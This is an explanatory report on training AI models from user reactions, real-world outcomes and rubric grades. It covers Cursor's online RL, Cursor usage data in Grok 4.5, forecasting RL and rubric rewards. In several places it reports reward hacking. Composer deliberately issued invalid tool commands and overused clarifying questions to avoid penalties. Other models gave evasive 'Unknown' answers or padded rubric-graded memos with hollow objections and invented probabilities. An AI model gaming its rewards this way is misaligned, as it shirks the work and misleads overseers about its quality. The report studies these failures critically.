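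A separate model used the customers' reactions to decide which attempts had succeeded. In the customer-service task it interpreted the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. A model that was better at interpreting reactions wouldn't have helped, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed.

Even a few mistakes could do lasting harm. In the shopping task, an earlier version of the reader mistook customers' polite resignation for success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among the accepted attempts tended to end with worse results (a correlation of −0.81). These were tiny models with simulated customers, so the exact numbers probably won't carry over to a commercial assistant. The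 basic problem should still occur there, because it comes from what users know, not from the model's size.

Users of a research tool can tell right away whether an answer addresses their question, whether the links work and whether the length is right, but they usually can't tell whether the search missed the most important paper. Training on their immediate reactions would improve the qualities they can judge, but could reward a confident tone instead of a thorough search. Programmers can check an answer by running the code, so a coding tool such as Cursor is a more promising source of feedback.

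An expert's edit contains more information than a rating. If the analyst lowers the model's estimate from 35% to 25%, the product maker learns that she thinks it was too high, and by how much. But the edit is still her opinion, and the model's estimate may have influenced it. The maker of a forecasting product can eventually score the model against the outcome instead. A literature-search product may never have an outcome to score against, so its maker would have to pay experts to check a sample of the answers, including ones that users liked.

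## What happened when Cursor's usage data was used to train Grok?

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, is the clearest public case of spillover. The company behind it first trained its own coding models on programmers' reactions to the models' suggestions. It then contributed trillions of tokens of usage data to Grok 4.5, a general model from SpaceXAI, the SpaceX unit formerly called xAI. Both companies acknowledge the transfer, but neither has published an experiment measuring how much the data helped.

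### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor began with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Tab was then handling over 400 million requests a day.

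Bad suggestions interrupt people, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. The model therefore does best by staying silent whenever the chance is below 25%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

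The calculation that improves the model is only valid for suggestions from the current version. So after each update, Cursor had to release the new version to users and collect new reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions. That makes the product better, but it's little evidence that the model got better at programming.

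### A new version every five hours

In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar method for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. Developers usually train such models in simulated environments. A simulated computer can be very realistic, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate, so Cursor used its real users. Each round has six steps:

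1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users.
2. Its software records how they respond, collecting billions of tokens of interactions.
3. Cursor converts the responses into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes.
4. A training program adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behavior more likely.
5. The new version goes through Cursor's tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch anything that has become worse.
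6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

A round takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to the current version's behavior. This matters because the rewards are noisy and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. With the new version, the rate at which edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor published them without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards, the same weakness as in Meta's experiment with heart emojis. Faster answers may also have made some users happier regardless of code quality.

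Composer also learned two ways to cheat. One exploited Cursor's practice of discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Because a discarded example couldn't bring a negative reward, the model learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In the second, subtler case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking them. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

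Like Tab's silence, both tricks work because a score of zero is better than an expected loss. Cursor wanted silence from an autocomplete tool, but an agent that avoids hard tasks isn't doing its job. The second trick could also raise the share of edits that users keep, because the model would attempt only safe ones. Cursor didn't report the number of edits alongside its test results, so readers can't rule this out.

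Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users complain when they don't get what they wanted. This argument is more plausible for a coding tool than for a forecasting assistant, whose users can't check an answer right away.

### From Composer to Grok

Before April 2026, Cursor had used its usage data to improve specialized coding models. That month it announced a training partnership with SpaceXAI. In May, Elon Musk wrote that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into a new 1.5-trillion-parameter Grok model and that there was more to come, according to a copy of his post on Backlist. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* reports that SpaceX exercised an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion shortly after its stock market debut.

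The companies released Grok 4.5 on July 8. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes it as the company's first model built for more than software engineering, suited to data science, finance, legal work "or anything else you do on a computer". SpaceXAI made it the default model in its add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and also sells it through an API. It is therefore a general model, and it is meant for autonomous work.

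The sale closed on August 14, according to Cursor (2026), so Grok was trained on the data while Cursor and SpaceX were still separate companies.

According to Cursor, the data covered "a wide-range of user interactions with codebases and software tools", from which the model could learn how developers work and how agents interact with their surroundings. Trillions of tokens is pretraining scale, and ordinary chat logs are too small to matter much at that scale. A coding tool's logs are far larger because they include the files a model reads before it answers. If each Tab request contained 1,000 tokens, 400 million requests a day would produce 400 billion tokens, although most of those would come from the same files sent repeatedly.

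The data also went into a different part of training than it had for Composer, which learned from rewards based on users' behavior. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes "supplemental training using anonymized Cursor workflow data", which suggests that the model mainly learned to predict the logged text, in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. SpaceXAI also used RL on "human and synthetic reward signals", but did not specify whether the human signals included Cursor users' choices to keep or reject code.

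### Whose data went in?

Cursor users control whether the company may train on their data through a setting called Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on customers' data when the mode is on. When it's off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editing actions and use them to train its models. In the company forum thread *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, a staff member confirmed that the same rules apply to Grok 4.5 in Cursor. One user in the thread had switched Privacy Mode off, hoping to improve future versions of Grok and Composer. Another was tempted to share personal projects but wanted to keep work projects private, which isn't possible because the setting applies to the whole account.

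Some people contributed less deliberately. New users choose a setting when they create an account, and Martisiute (2026) admits in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* to allowing training by accident. On a team account, the team's setting applies to every member, according to a staff reply to yu-iskw in *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*.

At the time of an earlier Grok coding model, more than half of Cursor's users had Privacy Mode on, according to Cursor's security page as quoted in *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. If that still held in 2026, fewer than half of users could have contributed data to Grok 4.5. This is a share of users, and the share of code may be different. Companies with valuable code probably turn the mode on more often than hobbyists do, so the training data may contain less professional work than one would expect from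 Cursor's customer list.

It's harder to say whether people who left Privacy Mode off had agreed to this use. Cursor's policy allowed it to train "our models" and, for accounts created on or after October 15, 2025, to share prompts and limited usage data with another provider when a user selected that provider's model. The policy didn't mention supplying logs in bulk to a company building a general model. Cursor went further in its listing in the app directory of Slack, a workplace chat service, where it promised that data collected with Privacy Mode off was "never for third-party training".

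Cursor could reply that Grok 4.5 was one of its own models, since the two companies trained it jointly, and the Slack listing may have covered only the Slack app. But someone who agreed in 2025 to help train Cursor's models would probably have been thinking of Tab or Composer, and SpaceXAI was a third party in the ordinary sense until August. The companies' descriptions of Grok 4.5 don't specify which user accounts or dates the data came from, or how Cursor anonymized it. Code is hard to anonymize because file names, comments and internal web addresses can identify the company that wrote it.

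Outsiders also have only the companies' word that Privacy Mode users are left out. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers found a potential problem in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent that Cursor was developing for SpaceX. The investigation suggests that Cursor's staff didn't consider their controls foolproof, though it doesn't prove that confidential data went into training.

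After the sale, Cursor also began to collect code in a new way. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Cursor switched on a code-hosting service for paid plans without publishing terms for the data.

### Other companies' answers in the logs

Cursor lets users choose among models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so its logs contain many answers from those companies' models. Both companies forbid customers from training competing models on such answers, and Grok competes with theirs.

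SpaceXAI hasn't explained how it dealt with this. The European disclosure form for Grok 4.5 has a section on synthetic data, meaning text that a model generated for training. The first version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), lists the company's own models and "a combination of internal models". The August revision, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), names Grok 4.3 and adds that the company uses "other models" for subjects where data is scarce. These other models could still be SpaceXAI's own. The section covers text generated for training, not answers that were already in a product's logs.

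Cursor could have avoided most of the problem by using only Tab and Composer sessions, or by deleting rivals' answers and keeping the users' requests. Some of the rivals' output would still remain. When a programmer accepts code that Claude wrote, it becomes part of her project and appears as her code in the input to the next model that opens the file, so a filter that removes Claude's messages wouldn't find it.

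OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor two weeks after the sale closed. It wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, citing its experience of Musk's companies breaking contracts. It proposed to cut off access on November 12. By December 3 it had made a new deal with SpaceX and reversed the decision (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX had by then renamed Cursor to Grok Build, a name previously used for the separate coding agent that uploaded users' repositories in July.

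### What the companies disclosed, and when

The most informative statement about the data came from Cursor's marketing. In the European form it completed on the day of the launch, xAI answered yes to a question about data from its other products but described only users' interactions with Grok. The form did not reveal Cursor's part.

| Date (2026) | Document | What it discloses about Cursor data |
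|---|---|---|
| July 8 | European training summary for Grok 4.5, first version | Nothing specific |
| July 8 | Cursor's announcement of Grok 4.5 | "Trillions of tokens" |
| July 14 | Grok 4.5 model card | Supplemental training on anonymized workflow data, in a footnote |
| August 12 | Grok 4.6 model card | The same, also in a footnote |
| August 12 | European training summary, second version | Anonymized workflow data used for Grok 4.6 |
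| September | Cursor's page on Grok 4.7 | Joint training, but nothing on usage data |

The earlier data also influenced Grok 4.6 indirectly. SpaceXAI built the model from Grok 4.5's weights and, according to its *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), used Grok 4.5 to write new fine-tuning examples. If a programmer deleted her Cursor history now, Grok 4.6 would still contain whatever Grok 4.5 had learned from it.

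Grok 4.7 may have broken the first of these links. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a new, larger base model and a longer RL run on tasks that take many hours. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), Musk has since said that SpaceXAI extensively revised the fine-tuning data for Grok 4.8, which could have raised or lowered the share of Cursor data.

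### Did the data make Grok better?

Grok 4.5 did much better than Grok 4.3 in the scores SpaceXAI published. The score rose from 44% to 53% on DeepSWE 1.1, a test of software engineering, and from 28% to 38% on RelBench, which includes forecasting from databases. On GDPval, where graders compare professional documents and analyses, the rating rose from 1085 to 1539. Under the usual formula for such ratings, graders would prefer Grok 4.5's work about 93% of the time.

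SpaceXAI argues that the skills an agent needs to fix a code repository also help it use tools, do research and automate office work. This would connect the Cursor data to all three results. Much of what the logs record is useful outside programming, such as searching files, noticing that a step failed and trying something else.

But the gains in office work could have come from any of the many other changes the companies made at the same time. They added research papers, technical problems and other knowledge work to the training data. They also built difficult RL environments, with large groups of agents constructing the tasks and engineers specifying how to check the solutions. According to Cursor, some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

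The comparison with other companies' models is also hard to interpret. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists Grok 4.5 at 54% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, below Anthropic's Opus 5 at 74%, but at 12.9% on a test of legal work, above Opus 5 at 11.7%. If the Cursor data had been the main source of Grok's strength, most people would expect it to stand out in coding. The legal result could come from general habits the model learned from coding logs, or from legal tasks elsewhere in its training.

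The companies accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own code in Grok 4.5's training data, which made CursorBench unreliable as a test of whether Cursor's data helped. It would otherwise have been the natural test, since it imitates real work in the editor. Cursor disclosed that the mistake gave the model an advantage of unknown size. It left the score out of its announcement and removed the code from the data for future models. The mistake shows that unwanted code could get through the companies' checks even when it was Cursor's own, though it doesn't bear directly on Privacy Mode.

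Grok 4.6 started from Grok 4.5's weights, so removing the code from later training data would not have removed whatever the model had already learned from it. On version 3.2 of the benchmark, Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2%. On version 4.0, with both models at the same settings, Grok 4.6 fell behind, with 40.4% to Sol's 41.7%. Grok 4.6 may have had an advantage on the older tasks from the earlier training, but the new tasks are also much harder and may suit Sol better for other reasons.

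SpaceXAI could settle the question by taking two copies of Grok 4.5 from just before the supplemental training, then training one on the Cursor logs and the other on the same amount of public code. Comparing their coding scores would show what the logs add for programmers, and comparing their legal, financial and forecasting scores would measure the spillover beyond coding.

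## Can forecasting questions train models as well as test them?

Cursor based its training rewards on programmers' reactions, but rewards for forecasts can be based on what actually happens. Researchers have trained open models this way since at least 2025. The models have become clearly better at forecasting, but there is much less evidence that they have improved at anything else.

A trainer needs only a resolved question and an archive of older news to make an RL task. A model's knowledge stops at its cutoff, the latest date its training data covers, so the trainer can ask it to forecast later events that have already happened. For a question that resolved in March, the trainer supplies only news from January and scores the forecast immediately.

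### Why the true probability earns the most

A common reward for a yes-or-no forecast is

reward = 1 − (p − y)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is the outcome, 1 or 0. The squared error, averaged over many questions, is called the Brier score, so a lower Brier score means a higher reward.

Suppose the event's true probability is *q*. The reward is 1 − (1 − p)² with probability *q* and 1 − p² otherwise, so its expected value is

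q[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)[1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the term *q*(1 − *q*), which comes from the event's own uncertainty. The last term is zero when *p* equals *q* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best forecast is the true probability. If the true probability is 25%, the average reward is 0.8125 for a forecast of 25%, 0.8025 for 35% and 0.75 for 0%.

The simpler reward 1 − |p − y| would not work because it would teach a model to forecast 0% for unlikely events. If an event's true probability is 25%, for example, the expected reward keeps rising as the forecast falls to 0%.

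### One question, eight forecasts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method, is built on comparing several attempts at a question with their average. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used groups of eight forecasts and reinforced those that received a higher reward than the group's average.

Suppose the question is again whether a central bank will cut interest rates before March, and the true probability is 25%. The model makes the eight forecasts below. Their average reward is 0.847 if the bank doesn't cut and 0.547 if it does.

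| Forecast | Difference from average if the bank doesn't cut | Difference from average if it cuts | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.143 | −0.357 | +0.018 |
| 20% | +0.113 | −0.187 | +0.038 |
| 25% | +0.091 | −0.109 | +0.041 |
| 30% | +0.063 | −0.037 | +0.038 |
| 35% | +0.031 | +0.031 | +0.031 |
| 40% | −0.007 | +0.093 | +0.018 |
| 50% | −0.097 | +0.203 | −0.022 |
| 70% | −0.337 | +0.363 | −0.162 |

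If the bank doesn't cut, training reinforces the 10% forecast most, although 10% was too low. If it does cut, training reinforces the 70% forecast most, although 70% was much further off. The 25% forecast scores best only on average over many similar questions.

The original version of GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This works well for math problems but distorts the scoring rule. In the example, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.21 if the bank cuts and 0.15 if it doesn't, so the division reduces the weight of a cut relative to no cut in training. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the effect in large groups. Applied to these eight forecasts, the formula gives a training target of about 19% instead of 25%.

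Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this distortion in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. A model trained with the division put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without it. In one answer, the model trained with the division described an event as improbable in its reasoning but gave a forecast of exactly zero.

### What the training has achieved

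In that 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Traders there buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. For a larger run, they added 100,000 questions written by a language model. The model in training received news headlines from before the forecast date. It trained on each question only once, because it would have started to memorize outcomes on a second pass.

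They tested it on 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

(Lower is better in both columns. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened.)

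The trained model beat the much larger o1 but stayed well behind the market. Combining seven forecasts may account for some of the improvement. A single model trained on only the first 10,000 questions scored 0.199.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated a one-share bet on every question. The trained model made $52 on bets costing $433, while o1 made $39. Almost all the trained model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40 and 60 cents. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still provide useful information about questions on which traders disagree.

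Most members of the team work at Lightning Rod Labs, which has its own system for generating forecasting questions. The company has since reported similar gains on larger models. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports a 27% improvement in the Brier score of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, enough to beat a model seven times its size. In the company's comparison of scoring rules, training on 7,076 questions improved the Brier score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 0.186 to 0.165. Always forecasting the share of test questions that resolved yes would have scored about 0.204. A logarithmic reward worked nearly as well and produced the best calibration.

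#### Questions written from the news

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) generates questions from news articles because prediction markets offer a limited supply. One language model wrote three questions on each of about 248,000 articles. A second model rejected questions that the article didn't clearly answer, chose the best one from each article and rewrote any that gave the answer away. This left 52,183 of the 745,000 questions. The training set cost $2,200 to produce, or about four cents a question.

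Most of the answers are names or places, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gives its best guess and its confidence in it. When Chandak and colleagues used only a version of the Brier reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct guess made with low confidence earned very little. Adding a full point for every correct answer reduced this to about 4%.

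The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, has 8 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as gpt-oss-120b. It had a better Brier score than the larger model on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, but gpt-oss-120b did much better on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

#### Mantic's experiment

Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, applied the method to gpt-oss-120b itself, using a training service from the AI developer Thinking Machines. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, which Thinking Machines published in March 2026, describes the results. Mantic trained the model on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" Its research agents gathered background for each question before training began. The model described several scenarios for when the event might happen, and software used these to calculate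 the probability that it would happen before the deadline.

Mantic tested gpt-oss-120b on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. On the scale it used, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved yes in the previous tournament, scores 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

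When Mantic trained the model without its research and scenario tools, the gain was only 3 points. Even after training, that version did worse than the untrained model with the research and tools.

The model could have learned during training how some of the test events turned out. Its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so some of them, along with their background research, came from after those events. The post doesn't describe a check for this, and Mantic compared the model only with models whose knowledge stopped before the tournament. The 2025 study and the OpenForecaster study avoided the problem by testing on events that came after their training data.

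Mantic has since trained an agent on top of a different model, Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that the agent was roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting on 200 questions, and cost a fifteenth as much per forecast. At that price Mantic could afford 100,000 forecasts about the companies in the S&P 500.

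### A benchmark becomes training data

The plainest case of a test turning into training material is Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published recipe with code that anyone can run. It trains a model on data from Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on prediction-market questions. Prophet Arena has no separate training set, according to a comparison by Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, so Thinking Machines divided the data by date:

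1. The 613 events that closed before October 20, 2025 are for training.
2. The 207 events that first appeared in the data on or after that date are for testing.
3. The recipe drops the 49 events that were open across the boundary.

One event can produce several questions, such as one for each team in a soccer match and one for a tie. The recipe keeps all the questions about an event on the same side of the split, which leaves 3,587 for training and 1,180 for testing. By default, it uses 1,024 of the training questions and 256 of the test questions. The model sees background articles but not the market price, makes 32 forecasts per training question, and earns the Brier reward.

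| Forecaster | Average reward before training | Average reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.750 | – |
| Always answering the training set's base rate | 0.771 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.800 | 0.829 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.795 | 0.848 |

These gains look small because even a lazy forecaster scores 0.771. Measured from that baseline, Qwen's advantage doubled and GLM's tripled.

Progress was uneven. Three-quarters of the way through, Qwen had fallen back to 0.807, and GLM dropped to 0.806 before jumping to 0.841 at the next check. With only 256 test questions, many of them about the same events, the final figures probably partly reflect luck. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data. Qwen3.8's responses reportedly put its training cutoff in early 2025, but its developer hasn't confirmed this.

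Prophet Arena's data has an MIT license, which lets anyone use it for almost any purpose, including training a commercial model. Training on the benchmark also works, but the recipe produces specialized versions of open models. It isn't evidence that a provider has used Prophet Arena to train a general model.

Ye, Wang and colleagues designed Forecast-Dojo from the start for both training and testing models. It has 1,338 Polymarket events for training and 230 later ones for testing, plus 18.8 million dated news articles that a model can search. All 12 models they tested were less accurate than the market. The best model had a Brier score of 0.546, compared with the market's 0.498. This version of the score adds up the errors for every possible answer and runs from 0 to 2.

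### Does the training help with other tasks?

The best evidence of transfer concerns calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, so its calibration can improve without it knowing more. Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting training improved calibration on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, and the reasoning tests GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. A product maker could use this to reduce false statements, for instance by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with less than 10% confidence.

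The paper's results on consistency are less clear. The researchers asked the model related questions about events up to 2028 and checked whether its probabilities fit together. The main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures, but the detailed table gives 15% and 4%. The table also shows that the model got worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

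Training on one kind of forecasting question doesn't necessarily improve a model's answers to another. Chandak and colleagues compared models trained on 20,000 questions of different types. Training on yes-or-no questions hardly improved answers to open-ended ones, and training on open-ended questions didn't help with yes-or-no ones. A mixture worked best overall. *FutureWorld* (2026) is more encouraging. It trained agents for eight days on yes-or-no questions about events that hadn't yet resolved, then tested them on a set that also included multiple-choice and numeric questions. The agents generally improved in most subject areas.

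No published experiment appears to have tested whether forecasting training makes a model better at coding, office work or other typical agent tasks. The AlphaBet experiment comes closest, because it trained an agent that could search a news archive, read articles and run calculations before giving its forecast. Training improved the agent, which was built on the open model GLM-4.5-Air, from a Brier score of 0.731 to 0.626 on Forecast-Dojo, about level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

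Ye, Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the agent had learned to find better evidence or only to make better use of it. They took the articles the agent had found before and after training and gave them to models that couldn't search. Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the untrained GLM all forecast slightly better from the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained GLM read the same articles, the trained one forecast better by about 0.06.

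The agent became a somewhat better researcher, but most of the improvement was in turning evidence into probabilities. Better searching could help an agent with other kinds of research, while the larger gain is more specific to forecasting.

Forecasting training can also make an agent do less research. OpenForecaster's method supplies the articles in advance and never rewards the model for looking anything up. After Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with this method, the model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4. A provider that added such questions to a general model's training might want to check that the model still searches enough on other tasks.

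### Leaks, luck and scarce questions

A leaked answer makes a test too easy, and in training it can make the model worse. More than 40% of the questions that OpenForecaster's pipeline selected contained the answer, although the instructions had forbidden it. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, probably because it had learned to look for giveaways that real questions don't have. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed. The main lesson of *Curating the Future*, the conference version of the paper, is that careful filtering matters more than quantity.

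News can leak answers as well. Publishers update old articles, and a search engine's ranking may reflect later events even when the user sets a date limit. Chandak and colleagues therefore used a fixed archive and withheld everything from the month before each question's resolution date.

A second difficulty is luck. In the interest-rate example, a forecast of 25% scores better than one of 35% by only 0.01 on average. But on a single question, the 25% forecast scores better by 0.06 if the bank doesn't cut and worse by 0.14 if it does. It would take about 300 independent questions like this one for the better forecaster's lead to reach twice its standard error.

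Levy (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much such noise matters. He trained a small model in three ways on math problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version earned rewards for getting close to the correct answer and solved about 75% of the problems. For the second, Levy treated each correct answer as a probability and replaced it with a random outcome, so that an answer of 40 became 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. This version solved about 65%. The third earned rewards only for writing its answer in the right format and solved about 67.5%, so training on the random outcomes was slightly worse than giving no useful reward.

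When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real questions, they ended up answering 50% to everything. He has since noted that he used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, which he says weakens his results on outcomes. The later successes with thousands of questions also show that the noise is manageable. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, still warns that rewarding only outcomes may teach some models to give the base rate instead of studying the question.

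Some researchers reduce the noise by replacing the outcome with an estimated probability. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained models to predict the winners of American football games in progress. Rewarding predictions based on the actual result failed, but when they instead used the past win rate of teams in similar situations, a small model became as well calibrated as the betting market. This method requires many comparable cases, which a question about a particular peace treaty or merger doesn't have.

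Levy trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to predict market prices, and its predictions came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did. But in a later post, *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, he reports that models trained on prices do poorly on other kinds of questions. He suspects that popular markets attract so much commentary that the model learns to find someone else's forecast instead of making its own.

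Good questions are also hard to find. Polymarket has many about cryptocurrency prices, Kalshi has many about sports, and all the main platforms have many about American politics. A new model trained on more recent text may already know the answers to last year's questions, so the trainer needs new ones. Mantic expects to need harder questions as models improve.

One partial solution is to use each event several times. Ye, Zhang and colleagues had their agent forecast the same 1,028 events on different dates, with only the news available on each date, producing 3,965 training tasks. This reduced the Brier score from 0.668 with one date per event to 0.626. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the market closed.

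### The limit set by information

In Levy's thesis, models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all stopped improving at about the same level. They had all read the same short news summaries, so he concluded that the summaries limited their performance, rather than their size. Some summaries were wrong. One included a false claim that a ceasefire had already broken down in a way that settled the question, and the model answered 100% when the market price was close to zero. Mantic's gpt-oss-120b, which couldn't add to the background research it was given, also stopped improving before the end of its training.

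The solution is to let the model search during training but hide anything published after the forecast date. For the experiments in his later post, Levy built date-limited tools for searching sources including old versions of Wikipedia articles, archived web pages and financial data. He used them to train DeepSeek V3.1, a large open model, for several thousand dollars. Its forecasts on 100 Metaculus questions were still improving when training ended, and were better than those of the large commercial models he compared it with.

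A hundred questions is a small sample, and Levy changed the tools and training questions along the way. But in March 2026 he entered one version of the model in live Metaculus competitions, where no outcomes were available to it, and it won a few hundred dollars. This suggests that what it learned with archived tools carries over to current events.

### Do the large providers train on forecasting?

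OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have said publicly whether they train their general models on forecasting questions. Mantic wrote in the March 2026 post on its experiment that, to its knowledge, leading models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5 had not been explicitly trained for forecasting.

Levy is more certain, arguing that providers are "clearly" not training on forecasting questions yet, because two years of progress, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, improved forecasts by less than his own training did. His argument is reasonable but indirect, and it doesn't cover models released since then. A provider could also have included a few thousand forecasting questions among many other RL tasks without a large effect on the results.

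Providers describe their training data only in broad categories, so they could be training on forecasting questions without having said so. A provider that wanted to start wouldn't need logs from a forecasting product, since it could generate questions from the news for a few cents each and score a model's answers against public outcomes. Those logs could still add professionals' own questions and corrections, which news articles rarely contain.

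## Can judgment without a checkable answer be rewarded in training?

Most research and advice can't be checked against an outcome the way a forecast can. If a city follows a policy memo, nobody learns what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Developers can still train on such work by having a model grade it against a rubric. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, this training improved models' research plans, research reports and medical answers, sometimes in fields it hadn't covered. Some models also learned to get higher grades while their answers got worse.

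### How a rubric becomes a reward

Suppose an assistant writes a memo on whether a city should charge drivers to enter its center. A transport expert has written five weighted criteria. Another model, the grader, decides which criteria the memo meets.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends one option and explains why | 5 | Yes |
| Estimates the cost of each option | 4 | Yes |
| States the strongest objection and answers it | 4 | No |
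| Gives a probability that traffic will fall by a tenth within a year | 3 | No |
| Reports current traffic figures correctly | 4 | Yes |

The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In this example, it is (5 + 4 + 4) / 20 = 0.65.

The model could raise its score by adding, "Some drivers will object, but the benefits outweigh the costs." A careless grader would count this as an objection and a reply, raising the reward to 0.85. If the model then invents a probability of 70%, even a careful grader has to accept it, because the criterion requires only a number. The reward is now 1.0, although the memo is no more useful to the city than before.

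A model's score depends heavily on the grader. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, had three models grade the open model Qwen3-32B's answers to the same medical questions. Qwen3-32B scored 0.147 with GPT-4.1 as the grader, 0.250 with Kimi K2 and 0.288 when it graded itself. GPT-4.1, the strictest grader, agreed most closely with physicians.

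### Rubrics compared with simpler rewards

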